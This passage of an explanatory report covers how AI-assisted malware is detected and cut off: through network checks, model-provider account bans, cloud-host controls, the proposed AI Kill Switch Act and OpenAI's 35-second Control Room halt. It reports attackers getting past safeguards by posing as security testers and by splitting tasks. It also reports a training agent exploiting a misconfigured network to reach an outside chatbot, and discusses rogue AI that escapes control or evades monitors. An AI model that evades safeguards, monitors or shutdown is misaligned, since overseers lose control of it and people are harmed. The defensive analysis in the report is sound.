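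Malware that only imitates model traffic causes a different problem. *What We Do In The Shadow (AI)* (Gilvarg, 2025) describes how threat hunters at Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, were looking for malware that used models when they noticed a program contacting a web address that ended in "/v1/chat/completions". OpenAI introduced this path for sending a conversation to a model, and many other providers have copied it.

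The program's request contained only a block of encoded text. It had no account key, model name or list of messages, all of which a normal request to a model contains. When the researchers decoded the text, they found information about the infected computer. The server, which ran on Tencent's cloud service, sent back encoded instructions that let the attacker run commands, take screenshots and steal files. The researchers could not rule out a model somewhere behind the server, but concluded that the address was camouflage.

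To see how unusual the request was, Akamai compared it with its customers' traffic to 151 model endpoints. All of that traffic broadly resembled the standard format, although some services used slightly different field names. Akamai therefore recommends flagging requests that lack the usual fields, especially when they go to an unfamiliar domain. To check the fields, defenders need to see inside the encrypted connection, which a DNS log doesn't show. A rule that is too strict will also flag legitimate services that have changed the format.

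The imitation also did not hide the program from other detection methods. By the time Akamai began its analysis, VirusTotal already showed the file as malicious, and the file had matched several YARA rules.

SesameOp, a backdoor that Gilvarg also mentions, used OpenAI's real service for command and control. The attacker could leave encrypted commands there for the backdoor to collect, and this didn't require a model to write anything. A team that trusted all traffic to OpenAI would have missed the backdoor, while one that saw the connection would have misunderstood how the malware worked if it assumed that the malware was "using AI".

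The two network checks consequently fail in different cases.

| Program | Does it use a model? | Alert on unexpected programs contacting known model services | Alert on malformed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's test script | Yes | May raise a false alarm | Usually no alarm |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Yes | Can catch it if the list includes Hugging Face | No alarm, because the requests are normal |
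| The program Akamai found | Apparently not | Misses it, because the server is on Tencent's cloud | Catches it |
| SesameOp | No | Can catch it | Probably no alarm, because the service accepts the requests |
| Malware with a model on the same machine, a setup PromptLock can use | Yes | Misses it | Misses it if the requests never leave the machine |

A team can't determine from either check alone whether a program is malicious. The checks are most useful on machines that should have no contact with models, where even one connection is worth investigating.

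### Malware that calls no model

All of these methods look for a model that the malware depends on while it runs. They find nothing in AI-written malware that runs without one, which probably includes FunkSec.

Finished malware may reveal little about how it was made. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink as a professionally engineered malware framework that one developer built in a short time with a commercial AI coding tool. Its quality led analysts to think at first that a coordinated team had written it. A security mistake by the developer, not analysis of the malware, revealed how it was made.

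Agent-run intrusions can escape the same searches for a different reason. If the agent runs on the attacker's computer, that computer contacts the model and the victim's network receives only the resulting commands, so there may be no prompt or key on the victim's systems to find.

Hunting for the model a program calls misses much of how attackers use AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that attackers were using AI to become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. They can do all of this before any program reaches a victim. If they use a commercial model, its provider may have records of the work, even when the victim has no sign that a model was involved.

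## The view that model providers should find and cut off the users

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all act on the view that model providers should find the people who ask their models to write ransomware and close their accounts. A provider receives such a request before the ransomware exists, and neither the future victim nor the police can see the request. The provider can also stop everything the user is doing with its models, including projects that haven't reached a victim yet, while a victim's security team usually deals with one attack at a time.

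Attackers also give models information they would hide from other people. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that an Iranian state-sponsored group, TEMP.Zagros, asked Gemini for help with a script that received and carried out remote commands. The script contained the domain name of the group's command-and-control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. An investigator working from the victim's side might have needed weeks to find either.

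But the head start can be short. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer whose malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude writing the code. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, a sign that the malware may already have been in use. A reviewer who read the conversation the next morning could have closed the account but could not have stopped that version.

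### How a provider finds an account

The first check is an automatic classifier, usually a smaller model, that scores prompts and answers for signs of a particular kind of misuse. Depending on the score, the provider can block the answer or send the account for review. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the model. Google says it strengthened both after several cases of Gemini misuse that it reported in November 2025.

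Providers also look for links between accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that overlapped with known hacking groups. Someone had registered at least one account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. A companion case study describes accounts whose users were developing password stealers and a remote-access program. OpenAI linked these accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because the users had posted evidence of their work in the criminals' Telegram channel.

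Such links can expose attackers before they misuse a model. In October 2024, North Korean hackers created four accounts with Anthropic, using network addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. The checks worked because other companies had shared what they knew, and would not have caught a group using new addresses and domains.

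Human investigators examine the most important cases and look for others that the classifiers missed. Anthropic found the Russian-speaking developer with Clio, a tool that analyses conversations in bulk while protecting users' privacy. The company's staff found a Chinese hacker through their own searches, which Anthropic calls ad hoc threat hunting. The hacker had been attacking Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases for nine months.

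An investigator can see patterns across an account's requests that aren't visible in any single prompt. An account may send several requests a second, far faster than a person can type, or feed a model large amounts of data while asking for little text in return. Anthropic saw both patterns in the espionage campaign it discovered in September 2025 and concluded that the model was sorting stolen data with little human involvement.

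Once investigators are satisfied that an account is being misused, the provider suspends it and revokes its keys. This is harder when the keys are stolen, because the account belongs to an honest customer whose products may depend on it. The attacker's requests are also mixed with the customer's legitimate ones. The provider has to warn the customer, who must then find the leak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one group that used a stolen key for about three weeks and a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

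Finally, the provider can warn the organisations under attack and share indicators of compromise with other defenders. These are details such as network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their own records. A ban alone does not remove an intruder from a network, so the warning may help an organisation that has already been breached more than the ban does.

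### The ransomware seller and the extortionist

Anthropic labels the misusers it tracks "GTG", for Generative Threat Group, followed by a number, though a group can be one person. GTG-5004, a seller based in Britain, had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller charged $400 for the basic program, $800 for a kit that included a console for managing victims, and $1,200 for a tool to disguise other programs.

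Anthropic judged from the requests of the seller, GTG-5004, that they could not have written the encryption, or fixed the program when it failed, without Claude. If that is right, the seller is close to the ideal target for a ban. Losing the model would slow down a skilled programmer, but it could put this seller out of business, at least until they found another model. Customers who had already bought the ransomware would keep it. Anthropic banned the account and introduced new ways to detect users who upload, alter or generate malware. It doesn't give the date of the ban, so outsiders can't tell how long the seller traded before losing access.

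GTG-2002 used the Claude Code agent to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent also analysed each victim's finances to suggest a ransom amount, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

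Here the provider could cut off the attack while it was under way, because the agent was carrying out much of it. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity, and gave technical indicators to what it calls key partners. But it acted after the thefts, and it reports catching no warning sign before the first victim.

### Ten days in September 2025

The best-documented case of a provider interrupting an agent-run intrusion is an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

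Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but doesn't explain how it defined a unit of tactical work, so the figure is best read as a rough measure of labour. The group's human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

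The model was also unreliable. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although the JadePuffer case followed less than a year later.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate", and worked with the authorities. Banning accounts one by one limits the damage sooner, but it may alert the attackers before investigators have found the rest. Waiting gives the attackers more time to do damage. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to some networks over to other teams, who may not have needed Claude at all, so those victims had to be told about the intruders before they could remove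 them.

Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, but that the group had by then avoided notice for long enough to launch its campaign. Anthropic probably saw the attack before most of the victims did, but it was still too late for some of them.

Google's action against PROMPTFLUX, the experimental program that used Gemini to rewrite its own code, was simpler. Google found the program and could also cut it off, because it relied on Gemini. The company disabled the assets behind it and used what it had learned to improve its classifiers and Gemini. The program was still in development at the time, which makes PROMPTFLUX a good example of early action but a weak test of whether a ban can stop a capable attacker.

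### The 2026 reports

The largest published count comes from Anthropic, which analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of them and investigators found others. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the analysis, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of the accounts, about 560, had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. One attacker may have several accounts, so there may be fewer attackers than accounts.

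Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they organise a model to carry out many steps of an attack, not by their technical skill. It has updated its classifiers to detect these users as well as requests for malware.

Its September 2026 report covers cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the main hacking cases show how varied the users have become.

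| Group | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-linked spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | Several companies breached; data taken from about 200 customers of one of them |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted |
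| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal operation | About 30 AI companies attacked in roughly four days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political hacker | 42 targets tracked, at least 14 of them entered |

GTG-20006 gives the strongest support for involving providers. It had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, rebuild their tools faster than defenders can write detections. The provider was in a position to watch the rebuilding, the part of the cycle that victims could not see.

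The same cases are hard for providers because the attackers move quickly. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes ten days, or even one, can't prevent a theft like that. Only an automatic block could, but automatic blocks are the kind that most often cut off honest users by mistake.

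OpenAI uses account bans against scams and propaganda as well as hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that wrote social media posts against building data centres in the United States. The most useful finding for malware is the more general one in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers seldom keep to one platform and may use different models at different stages. Each provider may then see only a few requests, none alarming enough for a ban.

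Google can partly solve this problem because it also owns Mandiant, an incident response business. Google Threat Intelligence Group explained in May 2026 that its threat reports combine Mandiant's work with what Google learns from Gemini. In principle, Google's investigators can compare what they find on a victim's machines with what somebody asked Gemini to do. Most other providers would need the victim's help to make that comparison.

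In September Google reported that it had disrupted several more campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets. In one intrusion SecurityBrief describes, the attacker used an exposed access token to enter a victim's cloud environment, switched on the AI services there, and requested more graphics hardware to run models. This is the stolen-key problem on a larger scale. To the provider, the activity looks like an established company expanding a new AI project, which is business the provider wants.

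### Attackers who look like defenders

Like attackers, professional security testers scan networks, test stolen passwords and write code that exploits flaws. A provider can't see whether the system's owner has agreed to this, so attackers can present their operations as legitimate security testing, as GTG-1002 and GTG-2002 both did. Attackers can also divide an operation into tasks that each look harmless.

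Supporters reply that a provider can judge the account as a whole. A genuine tester might ask for any one of the scans that GTG-1002 ran, but few testers would target 30 companies and government agencies in several countries at once, making thousands of requests. This reply is sound, and it describes how Anthropic caught the group, but a pattern takes time to form. A provider that waits for better evidence will wrongly ban fewer testers but let more attacks begin.

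Stolen keys weaken the reply further, because the account's history then reflects its owner's behavior rather than the attacker's. A burst of scanning from a hospital's account would stand out, but the same burst from a security company's account might look routine. Criminals also sell this kind of access. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic credentials to resell. The criminals who bought those credentials got accounts with innocent owners and a normal history of use.

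### What providers publish

Other defenders need details they can search for, but the best-known report, Anthropic's 13-page account of GTG-1002, contains no network addresses, domain names or file fingerprints. A company that feared it was among the 30 targets could learn from the report how the group worked, but couldn't use it to search its own logs for signs of the group.

Providers have some reasons not to publish an attack's technical indicators. Publication tells attackers which addresses to abandon, and a provider may be able to get the details to victims privately. Fingerprints of GTG-1002's tools would also have been of limited use, because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that legitimate security testers use too. The addresses it attacked from would have been more helpful, at least for checking past activity. However, private sharing benefits only those who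 receive the details. Anthropic gave the indicators for GTG-2002 to key partners, so a small hospital or church that was not among them may have gained nothing directly.

Anthropic has since become more open. Its August 2025 report named the ransomware seller's website and email address, and its September 2026 report lists indicators for several groups, including the network addresses from which ShinyHunters affiliates and the political hacker connected. These lists will go out of date quickly when a group can automatically replace its servers and rebuild its malware, but they still let an organisation discover a past breach, which matters when intruders may have been inside for months.

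It is harder to check whether the process works, because the provider decides what counts as misuse, searches its own logs, and announces the result. Outsiders can still confirm that some of the attacks Anthropic reported took place. Microsoft independently published a report in July on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to GTG-20006, and the Russian-speaking developer's malware was on VirusTotal for anyone to examine. A user of the social network X therefore overstated the problem by saying, after the September report, that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified" (The National, 2026).

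A count of banned accounts doesn't show how many offenders the provider missed or how many honest users it banned by mistake. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking in the year it studied. That would be an impressive result if 1,000 accounts had broken the rules, but if 10,000 had, more than nine in ten escaped. Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models has the same limit because it depends on the detectors whose quality is in question. An outside auditor could test those detectors with planted accounts, some imitating attackers and some imitating ordinary security staff, and publish how often they missed attackers and how often they flagged legitimate users.

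In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic argues that it should keep releasing models that people can misuse in this way because defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case. Providers have a commercial interest in this argument. It may well be right, but it depends on defenders being able to get help from models when they ask for it.

### Verified access for defenders

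A provider that can't tell a tester from an intruder by their prompts can ask for evidence from outside the conversation. In a verified-access programme, a security professional or organisation shows the provider who they are and what work they do, and receives an account with fewer restrictions on cyber tasks. Such programmes matter more when the settings for other users are stricter. Anthropic says that safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, but safeguards of that kind can also obstruct defenders. Hosted models have refused to help investigators during a real incident.

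Verification can reduce false alarms by letting the provider exempt known honest users, which raises the share of attackers among the accounts it checks. Suppose 10,000 accounts ask for help that could serve either attack or defence, and 100 of them belong to attackers. A classifier that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 90 attackers and 495 honest users, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts are malicious. If 8,000 of the honest users have verified accounts and the provider exempts them from the check, the classifier still flags 90 attackers, but only 95 honest users. Nearly half of the flagged accounts are now malicious, so the provider can act faster or set a lower threshold.

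Students, volunteers who maintain free software, and researchers without an employer may do valuable security work but have no easy way to prove it, which leaves them in the second group. They remain under the stricter rules, and if the provider lowers its threshold for cutting off users, they are more likely than before to lose their accounts.

The example also assumes that no attacker gets a verified account. An attacker who did would escape the check completely, which makes these accounts worth stealing. Anthropic reports that some groups already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model. All failed, but in the process it stole working keys from an AI vendor. A provider therefore has to keep monitoring verified accounts, perhaps with different thresholds, and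 be able to reach a named person quickly when an account shows unusual activity.

Identity is difficult to check. GTG-50020 also ran bots that got through automated identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces. Even a genuine identity doesn't guarantee that a user is honest. One of the students in GTG-10007 had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job at another. Many companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws in their systems, and a provider might reasonably accept a record of these payments as evidence of honest work. But one attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it had broken into and extorted.

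## The view that control should sit with whoever runs the computers

This view would put control with the companies that run the machines an attack uses, meaning cloud hosts and the AI laboratories that operate their own large clusters. An attacker who runs an open-weight model has no account that a model provider could close, but the model still needs hardware. If the attacker rents that hardware, its owner can switch it off without knowing which model is on it. The same applies to other machines the attack may need, such as the one that runs an agent's software or the server that receives stolen files.

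An agent may also have access to several models, as in the Telegram-directed campaign that Unit 42 traced. If the agent runs on a rented server, the hosting company can cut it off from all of them at once.

### What a host can see

A cloud host learns a good deal without opening a customer's files. To bill a customer, it needs a name, a payment method, and a record of which machines the customer used and for how long. It can log the IP addresses the customer signs in from. Its network equipment can also record flows, which are summaries showing a connection's two addresses, its time and the amount of data, but not the content.

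Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that hosts could use such records to help governments oversee very large AI projects. The arithmetic is simple. If a customer uses N chips for t seconds, each chip can perform at most P operations a second, and the work achieves a fraction u of that speed, the total number of operations is

C = N × P × u × t.

A thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, perform about 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. The host already knows the number of chips, their maximum speed and how long they ran, and has to estimate only the percentage of maximum speed they reached.

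Working out what the customer is doing is much harder. A steady load on one graphics chip could come from a ransomware gang's private model or a shop's customer-service chatbot. A server that contacts thousands of addresses in an hour may be scanning for weak targets, but search engines and authorised security testers also contact that many. Two hundred gigabytes leaving a server at night could be stolen documents or a backup. Some hosts also offer confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a customer's data in memory so that even the host can't read it.

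A host sees far more if it also runs the model, as Hugging Face did for PROMPTSTEAL. If the attackers had run the same model on a rented server, the server's owner would have seen only a busy machine and encrypted traffic. Hosts are therefore better at stopping attacks than finding them, and they often need a victim, a model provider or the police to tell them which machine to stop.

### From slowing a job to seizing a server

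A host has several ways to intervene short of switching off a machine. The table lists them from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Step | Effect on the attack | Possible cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle the job's speed, requests or bandwidth | Slows it and gives investigators time, but barely affects an attack that needs only a few commands | Slow service for the account's owner and the owner's users |
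| Revoke credentials | Stops the attacker from signing in or starting new machines, though running programs may continue | If the attacker stole the credentials, the owner's own automated services may fail |
| Block outbound traffic | Cuts the server off from victims, remote models and the attacker, while the program keeps running | Legitimate services on the machine stop working, and blocking a shared address can affect many customers |
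| Suspend the job | Stops the program for as long as the suspension lasts | Users lose whatever service the job supported, and some unsaved work may disappear |
| Shut down or seize the server | Stops everything on the machine | Every customer who shares the machine goes offline |

A host shouldn't always start with throttling. If a server is sending out a victim's files, throttling only slows the theft, so the host should block the traffic first. It should then revoke the credentials, or the attacker may sign in and start another server.

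Seizing computers is the hardest step to limit to a single target. In June 2011 the FBI raided a data centre in Virginia used by the Swiss hosting company DigitalOne and removed several racks of equipment. The New York Times reported at the time that the raid took unrelated websites offline, although DigitalOne's chief executive said the agents were interested in only one customer. Cloud hosts now use software to divide most machines among customers, and can usually cut off one customer without affecting the others. Police can therefore act more precisely with a host's cooperation than by seizing equipment.

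### Checking who rents the machine

A host that suspends a server achieves little if the same person can rent another under a false name. Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities, a practice known as "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out large amounts of computing power.

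Under their scheme, government and industry would agree on a threshold of computing power that would indicate work on the most advanced models, and would revise it as the technology changed. Hosts would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report any who posed a high risk. Egan and Heim compared this with export controls on chips. A seller loses control of a chip once it ships, but a host can limit how much computing power a customer rents and withdraw it at any time.

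The rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 addressed malware more directly. It grew out of an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, when officials were worried about foreign hackers who rented American servers and moved on before investigators could catch up. US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, even those who rented very little, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would have had to collect details including names, payment information and network addresses, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious hacking. The rule would also have let the department restrict or ban accounts from particular countries or people.

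By the end of 2025, Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which was the basis for the reports on model training. The 2021 order on customer identity remained, but the department had not issued a final rule, and US hosts still had no general federal duty to check who their customers were. Congress had not created one by July 2026, when Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that lawmakers had yet to agree on a federal framework for AI.

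A threshold protects the privacy of ordinary customers, but it exempts most people who might run a model for malware. Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reports on training. One chip from the earlier example performs about 10²¹ operations in a month, a hundred-thousandth of that threshold, but it could run a capable open-weight model the whole time. A rule that covered someone renting that one chip would cover nearly everyone who rents a graphics chip, including students and journalists. Hosts would then have to store identity documents, which would be a target for thieves.

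Identity checks also don't stop an intruder who uses a victim's cloud account, since the customer on record is genuine. They are more useful for limiting a cutoff to particular users. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Better identity records might have let American users keep their access, but would have required collecting every user's nationality.

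### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a law that would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, but the breach did not prompt the drafting. The posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face made the breach public, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

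That draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at cloud market prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer the technology to others through an online service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update the definitions every year.

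A cloud host that sells access to a large open-weight model could therefore fall under the bill if it earned enough from that model. A host that only rents out machines probably wouldn't, because its customers operate the models. The bill would cover the biggest laboratories but not most of the hosts that the hardware argument depends on. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes wider coverage. It asks governments to require developers, users, and services that host and run models to secure the systems they control, though this is a different duty from stopping a customer.

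The bill would require the companies it covers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version.

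The department could order a company to act only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by the AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds don't require any harm, such as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and "loss of control", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition excludes events during structured testing, so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would have counted.

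Ordinary criminal misuse fits these definitions badly. Even if the extortionist GTG-2002 had collected $500,000, the top of its usual range, from each of the 17 organisations, the total would have been $8.5 million, although the damage to victims could have cost more. The model was also doing what its user wanted. A lawyer might argue that its developer had not intended the user's goal, but the bill doesn't define "operator" or settle whose intention matters when the developer and user want different things.

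The provision on suspending accounts suits malware better. It covers accounts that pose a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service, and either the company or the government may identify them. But it only requires the company to be able to suspend them. The department's power to order a suspension still depends on a covered incident, so a company could be warned about a ransomware seller and, under this bill at least, be free to do nothing.

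After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (its trained parameters) and telemetry, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this, by audit or inspection if necessary. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company earning $500 million a year from its model, the maximum fine of $20 million for one day of defying an order would equal about two weeks' revenue.

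The U.S. Congress record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Two weeks later, Lieu said in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the continuing hacks by AI agents made the bill more urgent. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it becomes law first.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

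OpenAI already has a way to stop models across its own research computers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out different safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. During research the company can't yet rely on a model to behave well, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes how sandboxes and virtual machines separate each job from the computers it runs on, while a network barrier keeps the whole cluster off the internet. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they alert the security team and stop the job automatically.

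OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects to every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that produces the output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. The delay occurs because that infrastructure briefly stores the result of its last check that a job has permission to run. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

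The models also stop if Control Room fails. A technical fault can therefore interrupt legitimate research, but if the models kept running, one could escape a halt by disabling Control Room.

A large group of agents can still do a lot in thirty-five seconds. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow. If each of them issued one command every ten seconds, a group that size would issue 35,000 commands before the halt took effect.

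Deciding to stop a job can take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a badly configured part of the network and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. A faster switch would not have reduced the time staff spent working out what the alert meant, so the automatic stop matters as much as the 35 seconds.

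Control Room covers research, so it isn't designed to catch a customer who uses a released model to write ransomware. For released models, OpenAI relies more on training, classifiers and investigations of users. Control Room would also be hard for an ordinary cloud host to copy. OpenAI owns or controls the research jobs and can monitor everything its models write in them, while a host has usually promised not to read what its customers' programs produce. The host could therefore build an equally fast switch but lack the information to decide when to use it.

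### Who may give the order

A laboratory that wrongly halts its own research loses time, but wrongly halting a released model may cause problems for every business that relies on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this objection to the bill and suggests that companies keep a second model ready. This advice is sensible for a company that knows which model it uses, but a clinic that bought scheduling software may not learn until the shutdown that the software depends on a model.

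The bill would require emergency orders to be proportionate, and the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules. Its appeal process gives weaker protection. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The department would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department's review ended. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no limit on how long an order can last, and it provides no compensation for mistaken orders.

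Immediate obedience makes sense when an AI system is resisting attempts to stop it, because a week of argument would defeat the purpose. But shutting down an entire model because a few customers were criminals would be hard to justify if the company could suspend those customers instead.

Hosts and laboratories can usually suspend a customer under their own terms of service, without waiting for a government order. They know their systems best, but they lose revenue when they suspend a paying customer. Governments have less technical knowledge and might use a shutdown power for political ends. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill's sponsors argue that officials already shut models down by improvised means, and complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. A dedicated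 law would at least specify who decides and how to appeal.

Some of the companies want outside rules too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledges on OpenAI's behalf that leading laboratories largely set their own rules for the most serious risks, and calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane would apply the strictest duties only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems, and doesn't want safety policy to become a way of restricting open-weight models. Those limits protect small developers, but they also mean the rules don't cover small-scale, private use of a model that a provider can't see.

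Under a reasonable division of control, companies could stop individual accounts and jobs immediately, but only a public authority could shut down a whole model, and a court could review its orders within days. The bill comes close to this for whole models, except that the department that gave the order also conducts the first review.

### When nobody will switch it off

Some hosts, which criminals call "bulletproof", advertise that they ignore complaints from abroad. In November 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned one such company, Media Land in Russia, which they accused of serving ransomware gangs. Sanctions can make it harder for a host to receive payments or rent equipment, but they don't turn off its servers. Networks elsewhere can block traffic from the host's addresses until it obtains new ones. An attacker with a suitable computer at home doesn't need a host,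 and the nearest equivalent to one is the attacker's internet provider.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines a far more extreme case for the research organisation RAND, in which an AI system has escaped human control and spread across computers around the world. Asking each owner to switch it off would no longer be enough. Vermeer considers using other software to hunt it down or compete with it for computing power, shutting down the global internet, and detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

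None of these options would reliably stop the program. The hunting software might itself escape control. Shutting down the whole internet would require extraordinary coordination, because it consists of many independently run networks that can route traffic around a failure. Even then, the program could keep running on offline machines. An electromagnetic pulse would cut power to hospitals and water systems as well as data centres, and some of the computers might survive it. Vermeer concludes that governments would need to develop better options and coordinate their plans well before such an emergency.

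## The view that evidence must be saved before access is cut

Switching off an attacker's server stops the attack but erases the server's memory. Deleting an attacker's account with a model provider may destroy the only record of what the attacker asked the model to do. Many investigators therefore want defenders to copy memory, disks and logs before cutting anything off.

Responders need evidence long before a trial, to learn how the intruder got in, which other machines the intruder reached and what data left the network. A team that shuts down one infected computer without finding this out may leave the intruder another way in. The memory of a computer hit by ransomware sometimes holds the key that encrypted the files, as long as nobody has restarted the computer.

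### What disappears first

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) gives the standard advice, which is to collect evidence in "order of volatility", starting with whatever will vanish soonest. An AI case adds evidence at most levels of that order.

| Where the evidence is, most volatile first | What an AI case may add |
|---|---|
| The processor's registers and cache | Little that a responder could capture in time |
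| Memory, running programs, network connections | API keys in readable form; the conversation an agent is in the middle of |
| Temporary files | Scripts that an agent wrote for a single task |
| Disks | Saved sessions, agent instruction files, a copy of an open-weight model |
| Logs held on other machines | The provider's prompt log |
| The layout of the equipment and network | Which machine ran the agent and which ran the model |
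| Archives | Older copies of sessions and instructions |

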